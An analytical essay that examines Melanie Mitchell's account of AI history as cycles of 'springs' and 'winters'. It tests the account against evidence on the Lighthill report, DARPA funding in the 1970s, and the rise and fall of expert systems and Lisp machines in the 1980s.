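# Melanie Mitchell's account of AI history as springs and winters

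## What does Mitchell say about AI's springs and winters?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a research field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Since then, hopes and funding for it have risen and fallen. People in the field call a period of optimistic predictions and heavy investment an "AI spring", and a period when confidence drops and funders cut back an "AI winter".

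Melanie Mitchell studies AI, cognitive science and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. She finished her doctorate in 1990, during what she counts as the second AI winter, and has since written a popular guide to the field. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes the history of AI as a series of springs and winters, offers a reason for them, and expects more. MIT Press reprinted the paper in 2023 in the anthology *Mind Design III*. The history is brief, and most of the paper is about four mistaken assumptions that, in Mitchell's view, lead people to expect human-level AI too soon. Human-level AI means a machine that matches people across most mental tasks, rather than one that does a single job such as playing chess.

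### Two ways of building AI

Two technical approaches figure in the story, and their fortunes did not always move together.

Symbolic AI dominated the field for its first three decades. A symbolic program holds words or phrases as symbols, along with rules for combining them. Mitchell explains this in *The Roots of Artificial Intelligence*, the opening chapter of her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, using an early example called the General Problem Solver. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote it to imitate students working through logic puzzles aloud. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The program stores the current state (everyone on the left bank) and the desired state (everyone on the right). It uses an operator to move people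 across, checks each move against the rules, and tries to make the current state more like the desired one. The program doesn't use the meaning of "missionary", so it would run the same way if a programmer replaced the word throughout with "Z372B".

A neural network contains no such rules. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early one, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Suppose it has to tell whether an image of 18 by 18 pixels shows a handwritten 8. Each of the 324 pixels supplies a number $x_i$ for how dark it is, and each has a weight $w_i$. The perceptron outputs 1 ("this is an 8") if

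$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{324}x_{324} \geq t$$

for some threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. The weights and the threshold start at random values. A training procedure then goes through labelled images many times. It leaves the numbers alone when the output is right and shifts them slightly when it is wrong, and the weights on the darkest pixels shift most. With luck the numbers end up sorting the images correctly, though nobody can easily read a rule off them. Today's deep neural networks stack many layers of such units.

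### The story from 1958 to 2021

Mitchell starts with recent predictions about self-driving cars, none of which came true on time. In 2015 *The Guardian* told its readers that they would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. *Business Insider* forecast in 2016 that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million within a year. Several carmakers had also set 2020 as their target.

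She then quotes four forecasts from the field's early years. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which was funding Rosenblatt's work, expected the perceptron to lead to a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". In 1960 Simon declared that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In 1961 Claude Shannon, the inventor of information theory, predicted something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" in 10 or 15 years. And in 1967 Marvin Minsky, the founder of MIT's AI laboratory, said the problems of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Shannon's prediction should therefore have come true by 1976, Simon's by 1980 and Minsky's sometime in the 1990s.

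Simon's forecast is better evidence of overconfidence than the 1958 sentence, which is a reporter's summary of a press conference and gives no date for its prediction. Simon also restated his forecast in other words the same year. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes him expecting machines that could take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years".

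Mitchell places the first winter in the 1970s. She connects it with a 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of perceptrons, and with two discouraging government reports from 1973, one of them the British Lighthill report. Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s. Companies adopted expert systems, which apply rules drawn from human specialists in one narrow field. The Japanese and US governments started large programmes, and researchers did new work on neural networks.

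By the late 1980s these hopes had failed too. Expert systems were brittle, which means they broke down on cases unlike those their designers had in mind. Mitchell attributes this to human experts relying on common sense that they never think to write down. The neural networks of the time did well on simple examples but could not scale up to complex problems. Mitchell recalls that when she received her PhD in 1990, someone advised her to leave the term "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. This single anecdote concerns the term's reputation more than the supply of work, since her curriculum vitae lists a postdoctoral post at the University of Michigan from that year.

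In the 1990s and 2000s many researchers worked on machine learning, which builds predictive models from data, and were often careful to distinguish it from AI. Around 2010, deep neural networks began to solve problems that earlier methods could not, thanks to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training techniques, and optimism returned. Mitchell cites surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018 in which the median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2060. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had said in 2008 that it would arrive by the mid-2020s.

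But Mitchell also argues that deep learning is brittle. A network may pick up a statistical shortcut in its training data that gives right answers for the wrong reasons, and tiny, specially designed changes to an input can make it fail. In mid-2021, she concluded that "the AI cycle of springs and winters is likely to continue". She gives no date and does not say how large a fall in funding would count as a winter, so it is hard to say what would prove her wrong.

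In the 2019 chapter, Mitchell gives an earlier version of the story, as a cycle with two phases. New ideas make researchers optimistic, the press exaggerates, and governments and venture capitalists provide money. Then the breakthroughs fail to appear, funding dries up and start-ups fold. She writes that this has happened "in cycles of five to ten years". That is a bolder claim than she makes in the 2021 paper, which gives no such figure and whose dates would not support one. The first spring in that paper lasts from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, and deep learning rises about twenty years after the second winter begins. The abstract describes AI as having cycled "several times", but the paper's narrative includes two winters.

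Mitchell's earlier version also gives neural networks a separate history, in which funders lost interest in them towards the end of the 1960s while symbolic AI still had plenty of government money. Her 2021 version includes the perceptron book in the first winter, which makes the failure of one approach look like part of a downturn in the whole field.

### Why the swings happen, according to Mitchell

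A reader can accept all of this history and still reject the explanation, because Mitchell makes three separate claims. The first is that a pattern exists, which could be tested with budgets or counts of researchers. The second is that overconfidence drives the pattern, with funders paying because of the promises and stopping because the promises fail. Showing this would require knowing why the funders acted as they did. The third, which gets most of her attention, is that people are overconfident because they understand intelligence poorly. She qualifies this claim, calling poor understanding "one reason" for the cycles and saying that the four fallacies account "at least in part" for AI being harder than people think.

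Mitchell first discusses the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. When a program does something impressive in one field, as IBM's Deep Blue did in chess, people call it a first step towards general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

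A related error is to assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. Seeing, walking and chatting feel effortless because people are unaware of the work their brains do, and these tasks have proved harder to program than chess or Go. A forecaster who ranks tasks by human effort will therefore think that the hard part is done once a program wins at Go.

Mitchell also discusses "wishful mnemonics", a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976 for the habit of giving parts of a program names like "UNDERSTAND". With a neutral label such as "G0034", the programmer would have to show that the program understood anything. Mitchell extends the point to tests. If researchers call a dataset a test of reading comprehension and a program beats the human score, newspapers report that computers read better than people, even if the program exploited shortcuts in the data.

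The last fallacy on her list is that intelligence is all in the brain. People who believe this tend to think that a computer with the brain's processing capacity would need only the right software. Mitchell points to research on embodied cognition, which links human thought to perception, action and emotion. Her argument here seems the weakest of the four as a general argument, since evidence about how people think does not establish what a machine would need. She is cautious about it, saying it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated.

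The paper's list of fallacies is a selection. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, reports that Mitchell named five fallacies in a talk with the same title as the paper.

The fallacies Mitchell describes would explain a standing tendency to expect too much, but not why the mood turned up around 1980 and down a few years later, because on her account people were making the same mistakes throughout. Something else must explain the timing, perhaps new techniques or politics. Mitchell also does little to connect particular forecasts with particular fallacies. The connection is clearest for Simon. She quotes him saying that everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level, which would leave out most of perception, and he and Newell held that symbol manipulation was sufficient for general intelligence. She offers no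 such link for Shannon.

### The 1984 warning

The paper's opening quotation, which describes AI funding collapsing, also comes from McDermott. Mitchell says that he "was writing about a cyclical pattern in the field", but he was speaking, as chair of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and he describes no cycle anywhere in the discussion, which was printed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

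He reports "deep unease" among researchers who have been around for more than about four years, then describes a "worst case scenario" in which, five years on, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US military research programme, collapses because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". In this scenario, the Japanese government gets out of computing, every start-up fails, the big companies lose interest, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers rename their projects. He immediately adds, "I don't think this scenario is very likely to happen", and he doubts even a milder version. He raises the matter so that researchers will discipline themselves and educate the public.

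Mitchell's quotation from McDermott omits his doubt and the words "worst case". It also skips his sentences on Japan and the big companies without marking the gaps. She replaces his mention of the Strategic Computing Initiative with "[funding]", which makes the vehicles read like forerunners of Musk's cars. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that the vehicles were a test case for technology the programme meant to build into military systems.

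Members of the audience raised the idea of cycles. A mathematician said that most high-technology fields go through boom and bust, and recalled the glut of mathematics PhDs in the late 1960s. Two later audience comments also mentioned a boom-and-bust cycle. Someone else brought up a speech-understanding project that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had funded from 1970 to 1975, and the severe cuts that followed it. Ron Ohlander of DARPA replied that most of the agency's AI programme had stayed intact. So people in the room remembered an earlier setback, and McDermott may have been alluding to it when he mentioned the unease of more experienced researchers.

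The panellists disagreed about whether disappointment would cost them their funding. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University thought that people with false expectations would become better informed. Ohlander expected a shake-out among companies and steady or rising government money. Roger Schank of Yale feared that large firms had filled their AI groups with people who barely knew the subject, and that the presidents of those firms would eventually complain to the top of the Defense Department. Haigh judges that the collapse had arrived by the end of the decade, much as Drew McDermott had sketched it. The quotation is therefore decent evidence that a well-placed researcher saw, in the middle of a boom, how inflated expectations could end in a loss of funding, but not that he thought this had happened before.

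McDermott didn't claim the phrase "AI winter" as his own either. He said that "some" called the condition by that name, and that it had led someone to ask him whether a "nuclear winter" was when funding for nuclear weapons is cut off. (Nuclear winter was a much-debated hypothesis that soot from a nuclear war would cool the planet.) Brigitte Nerlich, in Making Science Public's *AI winter and AI bubble* (2025), repeats a common story that Minsky and Schank coined the phrase in 1984. But Minsky was not on the panel, and Schank, who was, spoke of "doomsday" and "dark ages" and never of a winter.

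The phrase was also slow to spread. Nerlich searched a database of English-language news and found that it caught on only around 2015, with a peak in 2016 and a bigger one from 2022. She also mentions talk of an AI winter in the 1970s but gives no example, and people may well have applied the name to that decade only in retrospect.

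## Did the Lighthill report start an AI winter in the 1970s?

In Britain, the Lighthill report led to a loss of confidence in AI that lasted almost ten years. Its effect is hard to detect in the United States, which had most of the researchers and money. American funding came with more conditions in the 1970s, but that change began in 1969, nearly two years before Lighthill was asked to review the field.

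### What Lighthill wrote

James Lighthill was a specialist in fluid dynamics who held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge. The Science Research Council, the main funder of science in British universities, was getting more and more applications for AI projects, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked him for an outsider's view. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting researchers and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it in 1973 with replies from four other scientists, and *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains all five texts.

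Lighthill sorted the research by its purpose. Category A was advanced automation, machines that replace people at a specific job, such as reading typed characters or working out a molecule's structure from laboratory data. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the "bridge" between them, and the letter also stood for "building robots". By a robot he meant a machine or program that imitated some human ability without doing useful work, including programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks. Researchers defended such work as a source of ideas for both automation and brain science. Lighthill thought that if this defence failed, AI was not really a single field.

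Lighthill found respectable results in automation and brain science, though fewer than people had hoped for. The bridge research had done much worse. Machines with a camera and an arm needed a great deal of computer time just to tell everyday objects apart against a plain background. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like a good amateur at an English county club, and their skill came mostly from a scoring formula that people had written. He concluded that programs generally did well when programmers put in a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject, but that the general-purpose program AI researchers wanted "seems as remote as ever".

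He blamed one thing above all, the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program is looking for a series of moves that leads to a goal, and it has $n$ choices at each of $r$ steps. The number of possible paths is

$$n^r$$

With ten choices per step, five steps give 100,000 paths, which a machine that checks a million paths a second can search in a tenth of a second. Searching ten steps takes nearly three hours, and fifteen takes about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three more steps in the same time.

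Programmers avoid the explosion with heuristics, rules of thumb for which choices a program should ignore. If a heuristic leaves three choices out of ten at each step, fifteen steps give about 14 million paths, and the same machine finishes in 14 seconds. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked. But people had to supply them, so he credited the intelligence to those people, and he doubted that any heuristic would prevent the explosion in a general system with a large store of knowledge.

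His survey also gives Mitchell's account some support. Lighthill wrote that most people in the field admitted to disappointment, and that the failure of inflated public predictions had embarrassed them further. In 1972, respected scientists were still writing to him about an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines that would exceed human intelligence by 2000.

Lighthill admired one recent success enough to add a postscript about it. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, had written a program that could hold a typed conversation about blocks on a table and follow instructions to move them. But a large computer could barely manage a slow conversation about a few blocks, and Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to stop anyone from extending the method to a much wider subject.

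### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, thought that B should stand for "basic". He believed this research had its own aim of finding out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they are useful or resemble a brain. He pointed out that it had produced programming languages on which the other two categories relied. He argued that robots also had a scientific purpose, because a machine with a camera has to cope with shadows and missing edges that a person would correct before typing in a description. Researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, he said, and finding good heuristics was part of their research. He conceded that nobody could yet make a program invent its own heuristics.

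He was harsher about British AI than about AI in general. He wrote that much of the British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and that Britain had so few first-class people that spending a large sum such as £1 million at once would be a mistake. So even a firm opponent of Lighthill's conclusion did not think that British AI was flourishing.

Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics. He thought it would be odd to describe building them as the link between aircraft and birds. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers without asking for their opinions.

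The other two replies were friendlier to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with him and argued that AI was taking credit for ideas from elsewhere in computing. But Needham thought it would be "disastrous" to deny AI as a whole any support, and equally so to give it privileged access to money. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who also worked at Edinburgh, thought AI's main scientific value lay in what it could reveal about human thought, but he had some sympathy with Sutherland's case for basic research.

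The best reply came from John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, who also debated Lighthill on BBC television in 1973. In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, McCarthy argued that Lighthill's three categories had no place for the field's main work, which was to study problems and the information needed to solve them, regardless of who or what solved them. Lighthill had praised a conventional automatic landing system that outperformed pilots. McCarthy answered that the system had radio signals to guide it and a runway guaranteed to be clear, whereas a plane that had to find a dirt strip by sight and check it for cows and potholes would need AI.

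McCarthy also criticized his own field. He complained that researchers wrote papers announcing that a program had done something new without explaining how it worked. Every so often, he said, someone invented a general scheme for intelligence, such as the General Problem Solver, and published predictions that depended on the scheme being right. He judged AI "only moderately successful" so far. Although he rejected the report, he agreed that overconfident forecasts had been a problem. His diagnosis is narrower than Mitchell's four fallacies, but it has the advantage of linking particular predictions to a specific mistake, the belief that one formalism could represent any kind of knowledge.

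### Who wanted the report, and why

Lighthill called his survey independent, but the historian Jon Agar found in Lighthill's papers at University College London and Michie's at the British Library that the council had given it a "preliminary steer", in Agar's words (*What is science for?*, 2020). The papers also support part of Michie's complaint. Lighthill listed people to contact, and everyone Agar names from the list worked in Britain.

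The council had reasons to worry about Edinburgh in particular. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council had helped to set up Michie's department with a large grant in the 1960s, and by the early 1970s it worried that British AI was not delivering what researchers had promised. Members of the department were also quarrelling, badly enough for the university to consider moving Longuet-Higgins's group out of it. Edinburgh also wanted the council to buy it an expensive American computer, the DEC System 10, which most American AI researchers used to run their programs.

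Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, says that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, a stronger claim than Agar's "preliminary steer". The published text doesn't show whether Haigh is right, because Lighthill removed all his specific comments on British research before it went to print. He was more open in a 1982 letter, quoted by Agar, in which he wrote that the changes following his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill was defending his own record, but the letter leaves little doubt that he had Michie's laboratory in mind.

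Agar's main argument concerns Lighthill, who believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He held back his 1952 paper, which founded the study of sound made by moving air, for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. A reviewer with these views would naturally prefer automation to general theories of intelligence. But Michie was closer to industry than the label "building robots" suggests, since he had helped start a company to sell software written in his department.

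Lighthill's division of the field probably came from Michie, too. In a report on British computing research in 1964, Michie had drawn a dumbbell with advanced automation at one end and computer-based brain research at the other, joined by a bridge with a question mark on it. Lighthill's division is so similar that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his categories from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

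This history complicates Mitchell's explanation but does not overturn it. The council was worried about unmet promises before Lighthill began. But it was also dealing with a divided department and a request for costly equipment, and it chose a reviewer whose idea of good science was bound to count against the work he was reviewing.

### What Britain lost

The damage was real, but its duration is better documented than its size. An overview attached to the online edition of the symposium describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, which "persisted for almost a decade". Research continued during those years. The next attempt at a major programme followed a meeting in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey Programme, a government scheme for computing research.

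The University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* divides the history of its AI department into four periods and ends the first with the report. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie calls the result a "shotgun divorce" between researchers who studied the mind and those who built practical systems, and refers to an "AI winter" for people who stayed in Britain. He had more reason than anyone to remember it that way, and Lighthill's claim that Edinburgh flourished is just as biased. Haigh mentions a reported collapse of British support but gives no figure for it.

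Lighthill had supported automation and brain research, so the losses probably fell mostly on general-purpose AI and robotics, and above all on Michie. The council also had advice from a panel of its own computing committee, which had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence, as Michie pointed out in his reply.

Michie put the American AI effort at at least twenty times the British one. If he was right, even a complete halt in Britain would have cut the two countries' combined research by less than 5 percent. A winter across the whole field would have required large cuts in America.

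### Did American funders follow?

Some Americans took the report seriously enough to protest, and in May 1973 eleven researchers from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere wrote a joint letter to Flowers. Their protest doesn't show whether American funders acted on the report.

Mitchell also describes a second discouraging report from 1973, by an "American Study Group" at the Defense Department, but she cites no source for it. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing, says that the Lighthill report led the department to set up a panel of this name to assess DARPA's AI programme. The panel included some leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. Its views reached George Heilmeier, who later became DARPA's director. But the book's relevant chapter cites no report by the panel, and it relies mainly on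 published accounts and interviews rather than the agency's records. There is reasonable evidence that the panel existed, but much less that it published a damning report in 1973.

According to the same history, the two reviews moved DARPA money from robotics towards research with a definite military purpose. This hurt SRI, a California research institute that had committed itself to a mobile robot called Shakey. The claim rests on a 1982 study by James Fleck, but a note quotes the AI researcher Saul Amarel, who flatly disagreed and said of the Lighthill report that "it didn't affect this country".

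DARPA had started to tighten control of its AI funding well before the Lighthill report. In the 1960s it funded a few well-connected laboratories without formal competition or specific deliverables. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts took over its computing office and gave AI a separate line in the budget, so he had to justify the spending to the Pentagon and Congress. In November of that year, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to the military.

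Haigh dates this law to 1973, around the time of the Lighthill report, but the National Research Council identifies it as Public Law 91-121, dated 19 November 1969. The earlier date must be right, because the number shows that the 91st Congress passed the law, and that Congress sat from 1969 to January 1971. The law cannot have been a response to Lighthill. It also had little to do with disappointment in AI, since it covered all the department's basic research and arose from public unease about military influence on universities.

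The clearest American funding cut of the decade did involve disappointed hopes. In 1971 Roberts began the speech-understanding programme mentioned at the 1984 panel, at $3 million a year for five years, with a second five-year phase planned. He wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came close to the programme's targets and may have beaten them. But nobody had agreed at the start exactly how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers decided that the programme had failed. DARPA cancelled the second phase.

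This case fits the pattern of large promises followed by cuts, but imperfectly. J.C.R. Licklider, who had twice run DARPA's computing office, said the project had met its main objectives but that this "wasn't enough to save it".

The National Research Council says that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much" in the 1970s, although the agency asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. The council's year-by-year spending tables begin only in 1984, so they don't show how much funding changed in that period. If the council's statement is accurate, the three main university laboratories kept most of their income.

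### Machine translation and perceptrons

American funding did collapse for one branch of AI, machine translation, but this happened in the middle of Mitchell's first spring. Military agencies had invested heavily in machine translation. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, published a damning review, and Haigh reports that the money dried up. Lighthill cited the review as proof of the field's "most notorious disappointments". Yet people usually remember the mid-1960s as a golden age for AI, because the laboratories at MIT and Stanford were doing well.

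Minsky and Papert's book on the limits of perceptrons, *Perceptrons* (1969), is another poor fit for a winter across the field. A small example shows the kind of limit involved. Suppose that a perceptron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 \geq t$. With both inputs at 0 the output has to be 0, so $t$ must be greater than 0. With one input on, the output has to be 1, so $w_1 \geq t$ and $w_2 \geq t$. But then

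$$w_1 + w_2 \geq 2t > t$$

and the perceptron also outputs 1 when both inputs are on, which is wrong. No choice of weights avoids this, although an extra layer of units does.

A result like this could discourage people from funding simple neural networks, but it gave nobody a reason to stop funding symbolic AI. Haigh notes that four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, were AI researchers, and all four, including Minsky, favoured the symbolic approach.

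Lighthill, by contrast, saw promise in models of neural networks, provided that their builders paid attention to real brains. His harshest criticism was of the general-purpose programs of the symbolic tradition. The causes of Mitchell's first winter therefore include separate attacks on two rival kinds of AI, and neither attack would have persuaded a funder to give up on both kinds.

### A field that kept growing

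Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. He looked at the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew by about 19 percent a year before the report and about 23 percent a year after it, in what should have been the worst of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978.

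He cites other signs that the field was healthy. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in Google's collection of digitised books throughout the decade, after stalling in the mid-1960s. The book data are weaker evidence, because books attacking AI use the phrase as often as books praising it.

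Membership figures don't measure funding. Joining a society costs little, and SIGART's own bulletin later observed that the American AI community included many people in other fields who merely thought that AI might be relevant to them. They could keep joining while the big laboratories lost grants. Haigh allows for this, and accepts that any slowdown at DARPA would have hurt a few elite sites most. But his figures do rule out a general departure from the field. If an AI winter requires both lost confidence and reduced funding, Britain had one, at least in the research that Lighthill attacked. The American evidence shows a cancelled speech programme, trouble at SRI and a stricter sponsor, while interest in AI was growing faster than before.

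Haigh also suggests why the decade has a worse reputation than these figures would predict. Researchers from the elite laboratories were most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so their troubles shaped how the whole field remembered the 1970s.

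## What collapsed in the late 1980s, and do the two downturns make a cycle?

Haigh finds no AI winter in the 1970s but has no doubts about the later one. In Communications of the ACM, he describes a bubble around expert systems that grew in the 1980s, largely on government money, followed by a two-decade slump.

### How an expert system works

An expert system keeps its rules separate from its inference engine, the program that applies them. A text from 1985–86 in the archive of the Computer History Museum includes a rule from a system that diagnosed faults in an industrial cooker. Simplified and split in two, it looks like this:

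1. IF the cooling spray is at the wrong temperature AND the air signals to and from its controller are correct, THEN the valve is suspect.
2. IF the valve is suspect AND the valve is not open, THEN the valve is faulty.

A technician types in the temperature and the signals, which match the conditions of rule 1, so the engine adds "the valve is suspect" to its list of facts. If the technician then reports that the valve is shut, both conditions of rule 2 hold, and the program identifies the valve as the fault. Programmers call this forward chaining. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a possible answer, such as a faulty valve, and looks for facts that would establish it.

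Suppose that a cleaner has shut the valve by hand and hung a sign on it. The program still reports the valve as the cause, because nobody wrote a rule about cleaning. This is the brittleness Mitchell describes. The specialist never mentioned such signs because any person would read them. A programmer can add an exception to rule 2, but other exceptions will turn up, and each new rule may conflict with the old ones. In a system that people use every day, brittleness therefore shows up partly as maintenance costs.

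Even the first set of rules took a lot of work. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it. MYCIN, a Stanford system for medical diagnosis, took 20 person-years to reach 475 rules, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's main AI programme of the 1980s.

### How big was the boom?

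The most persuasive example of an expert system was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon delivered to the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in 1980. DEC sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and XCON turned a customer's order into a complete, workable configuration. The first release had 480 rules. DEC later claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

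Start-ups and large firms rushed to copy this success. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis based on interviews and press reports, cites 1986 forecasts of a $2 billion to $12 billion AI market by 1990, while actual revenues averaged around $400 million. Phillips warns that reputable magazines gave very different figures for the same year, but even a large error would leave the forecasts far too high.

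Some of the money went into Lisp machines. Most AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that lets a program create and extend lists of symbols while it runs, which takes a lot of memory. On the PDP-10, a shared computer, Lisp stored the address of each item in 18 bits, so a program could refer to at most

$$2^{18} = 262{,}144$$

memory locations. Researchers at MIT designed a machine for a single user that could reach more memory and ran Lisp efficiently. In 1980 a group drawn mostly from MIT's AI laboratory founded a company, Symbolics, to sell such machines.

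Governments joined in. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1981 and involved industry and universities, aimed to make AI a reality by 1992. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind MYCIN, campaigned for an American response and warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing. He was not a neutral observer, since he had co-founded three AI companies. Two firms he helped start, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, later won DARPA contracts for general-purpose expert-system software.

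Those contracts came from the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for the programme, estimated its cost at about $600 million over five years, with $50 million in the 1984 budget, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. The money was meant to fund a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 rules a second, and DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that ran 12,000 a second. Faster computers could help with the speed, but people would still have had to write the rules, which at MYCIN's pace would have taken more than 1,200 person-years.

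### What fell, and by how much?

Hardware sales fell early and sharply. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports that the company's product revenue fell 45 percent in two years, from $101.6 million in its 1986 financial year to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. Its income from training and other services doubled over the same period, but only to $25.5 million. Texas Instruments, which also made Lisp machines, lost money on AI and industrial automation in 1987, partly because a major customer went bankrupt. In *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately*, Tech Monitor presumed that the customer was Symbolics's rival Lisp Machine Inc.

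The four leading American expert-system companies, Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, lost money and cut staff in 1987 and 1988, but they survived for years afterward. According to Senator, other firms bought Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference in 1999, Teknowledge closed sometime between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019.

Sales of expert-system software may even have grown after the crash. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), published in a trade newsletter, estimated that American vendors' income from tools and related consulting rose from $87.8 million in 1988 to $104.7 million in 1989. The newsletter's editor, Paul Harmon, declared "the AI winter is over". His figures are rough: he admitted that the method was "less than scientific", his text and table are inconsistent about mid-priced tools,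 and his readers built expert systems for a living. But the details are useful because they show buyers moving from Lisp to tools that ran on their companies' mainframes. Income from mainframe tools doubled in 1989, from $11 million to $22 million.

The decline was slower and lasted longer for researchers. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Research grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdocs most, but he found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. AI was becoming a standard part of a computer science degree. In 1991 the ACM and another professional society, the IEEE Computer Society, included AI and robotics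 among ten subjects that every student should cover.

Strategic Computing never got all the money in its plan. It received $68.2 million instead of $95 million in 1985, and about $104 million instead of $150 million in 1986. But its funding peaked at $132 million in 1988, when Symbolics was already in deep trouble. DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and its combined budget for AI and robotics fell by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. The agency then restored much of its funding for basic AI research for 1991. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme had some remarkable technical successes but never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. One of its expert systems, which tracked the readiness of the US Pacific Fleet's ships, took 90 minutes to do work that took the staff 15 hours.

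### Was brittleness the cause?

The history of Cyc supports Mitchell's view that expert systems failed because they lacked common sense. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in the 1980s to give computers this everyday knowledge, and he estimated that writing it all down would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc now has some 30 million rules, but Haigh judges that the grand vision failed, partly because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build. That failure suggests that common sense was hard to add.

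But brittleness is a poor explanation for which products failed first. Expert systems were at least as brittle in 1982, when sales were rising, as in 1987. Cheap general-purpose computers explain the fall of Lisp machines much better. Chips for ordinary workstations improved quickly because they had a huge market, and once those machines ran AI programs well enough, few customers had a reason to pay for special hardware. Graylin and colleagues also blame Symbolics itself, which had no agreed goal, tried to make everything from chips to email software, and lost its chairman and chief operating officer after they fell out. Expensive AI workstations had never mattered much in Britain, where d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that businesses mostly built their expert systems on personal computers.

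Another serious problem was that expert systems fit poorly with company databases. An expert system that approved loans, for example, needed customer records, which a company usually kept in a database on its main computer. If the system ran in Lisp on a separate machine, someone had to write software to connect the two, and few corporate programmers knew Lisp. Phillips thinks this is why companies put so few of their expert systems to use. The 1989 sales figures fit her explanation, because customers who were abandoning Lisp tools for mainframe tools were still buying rule-based software, which was just as brittle but worked with their other systems.

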